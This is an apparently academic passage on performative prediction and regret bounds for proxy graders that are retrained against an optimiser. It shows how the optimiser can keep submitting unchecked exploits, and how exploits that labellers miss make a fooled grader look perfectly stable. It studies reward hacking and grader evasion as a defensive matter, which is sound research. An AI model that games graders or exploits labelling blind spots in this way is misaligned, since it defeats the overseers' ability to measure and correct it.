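Suppose a grader checks reports of kind k with probability θₖ, and its limited budget means these probabilities add up to at most 1. A check always catches an exploit, so the loss on an exploit of kind k is 1 − θₖ. This loss is linear in θ and lies between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. The list of possible exploits is longer than the number of rounds. The optimiser always submits the kind that the grader is least likely to check, and takes the first on the list if there is a tie.

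In the first round, the grader checks nothing and the optimiser submits exploit 1. After each round, the developers divide the budget equally among the exploits found so far. The optimiser then submits the next exploit on the list, which the grader does not yet check. Every report in every round is therefore a successful exploit, and the average loss is 1.

Any fixed grader on the same data would face T different exploits, one per round. Its probabilities of catching them add up to at most 1, so it would catch at most a fraction 1/T of them on average. The stability gap is therefore at most 1/T. After 1,000 rounds the mixture is stable to within 0.001, although it has never caught an exploit. Between successive rounds, chi-squared is infinite and total variation is 1, so behaviour never settles.

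The mixture is stable here because the budget makes every alternative almost equally bad. Giving the grader more capacity causes a different problem. Suppose it can store a separate score for every kind of report, and the optimiser submits a new kind in every round. Half of the new kinds are harmless, with a true value of 1, and half are exploits, with a true value of 0, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The best guess for a new kind is ½, which gives a squared loss of 0.25. A fixed grader with the correct score for every kind would have no loss, so the expected regret over T rounds is at least 0.25T, and the average per round does not approach zero.

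This does not contradict the theorem. With N separate scores between 0 and 1, the width W of the model set is √N, so the gradient-descent bound is proportional to √(N/T). The bound becomes informative only when rounds far outnumber kinds of report. A real grader is somewhere between these two extremes, because it can recognise a new exploit that shares features with old ones. How much retraining helps then depends on how well the grader generalises, which the regret theorem does not address.

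### When another grader would have done better

In the checking example, no grader could have prevented more than a tiny fraction of the exploits. A stable mixture can also be bad when a much better model is available.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is "yes" with probability p + 0.01 when the prediction p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 when p is higher. Randomising between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly stable and well calibrated, but the squared loss is about 0.25. Always predicting 0 would make "yes" happen only 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01. The stability test does not reveal that 0 is better, because it evaluates that prediction on data generated under the randomised predictions, where half the outcomes are "yes" and the loss would be 0.5.

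*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that ordinary retraining can converge to the worst model available, so randomness is not the cause of such failures. In one instance of the paper's example, the outcome is z = 0.75θ and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to 0. But the loss of a deployed model is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0.

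Researchers in online learning had noticed the underlying problem earlier. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner, because regret compares the learner with a rival who makes different choices while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner's. An algorithm can therefore achieve low regret by learning to "make its competitors look bad". In the checking example, the optimiser's constant switching makes every fixed grader look bad.

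Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss a fixed choice would have had if the adversary had reacted to that choice all along. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary with unlimited memory. Their adversary picks one possible first move and, if the learner makes it, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for more than m rounds before judging it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the approach to games in which the adversary's response settles once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes. It is one of several recent works that treat ordinary regret as inadequate here.

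For proxies, the simplest version uses a short list of candidate graders, and the developers evaluate each one only on the behaviour it provokes. If the response has no memory of earlier graders, EXP3, a standard algorithm that Arora and colleagues discuss, has a regret of at most √(7TK ln K) for K candidates over T rounds. With 10 graders and 100,000 rounds, its average loss is within about 0.04 of the best grader's loss after deployment. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than stability and still needs no sensitivity bound. But it covers only the graders on the list, and even the best of them may be easy to exploit.

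### Catastrophic exploits and missing labels

The theorem assumes a bounded loss, and a larger bound can mean many more rounds of training. Suppose ordinary failures have a loss of at most 1, but one exploit has a loss of 1,000. If the developers keep the true scale, gradients can be a thousand times larger, and gradient descent then needs 22.5 billion rounds instead of 22,500 to reach a gap of 0.01. If they cap the loss at 1, the exploit counts the same as the worst ordinary failure, and one occurrence in 10,000 rounds adds at most 0.0001 to the average loss.

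Deploying the mixture also means reusing old proxies, and each draw has probability 1/T of picking the one that led to the catastrophe. The developers can exclude that one, and with losses between 0 and 1, removing one of T models raises the gap by only slightly more than 1/T. But they can do this only after the catastrophe, because the algorithm learns about the response to a model by deploying it. The first use of every exploit therefore happens in the real world.

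Each sample must also reflect the full response to the current model. If users take a month to discover an exploit and the developers collect their data after a week, the sample does not come from D(θₜ) as the theorem defines it. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations that react to the whole history of deployments, but they reach a weaker conclusion, that the deployed sequence of models was nearly as good on average as any fixed model on the same data. This guarantee does not cover deploying those models again. An optimiser that has collected exploits over 1,000 rounds could use all of them against the first proxy, which was originally exposed to only one.

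Finally, the algorithm uses recorded losses, which are correct only if the labels are. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the labels are wrong for a fraction u of the data, the true stability gap can exceed the recorded one by as much as 2u, or 0.1 if labellers miss exploits in 5% of reports. An optimiser that gets more reward from exploits that labellers miss will tend to increase u. In the extreme case, every report is a worthless exploit that the labellers mark as excellent. A grader that gives them all full marks is wrong about every report, but its recorded loss is zero, so it is perfectly stable on the recorded data.
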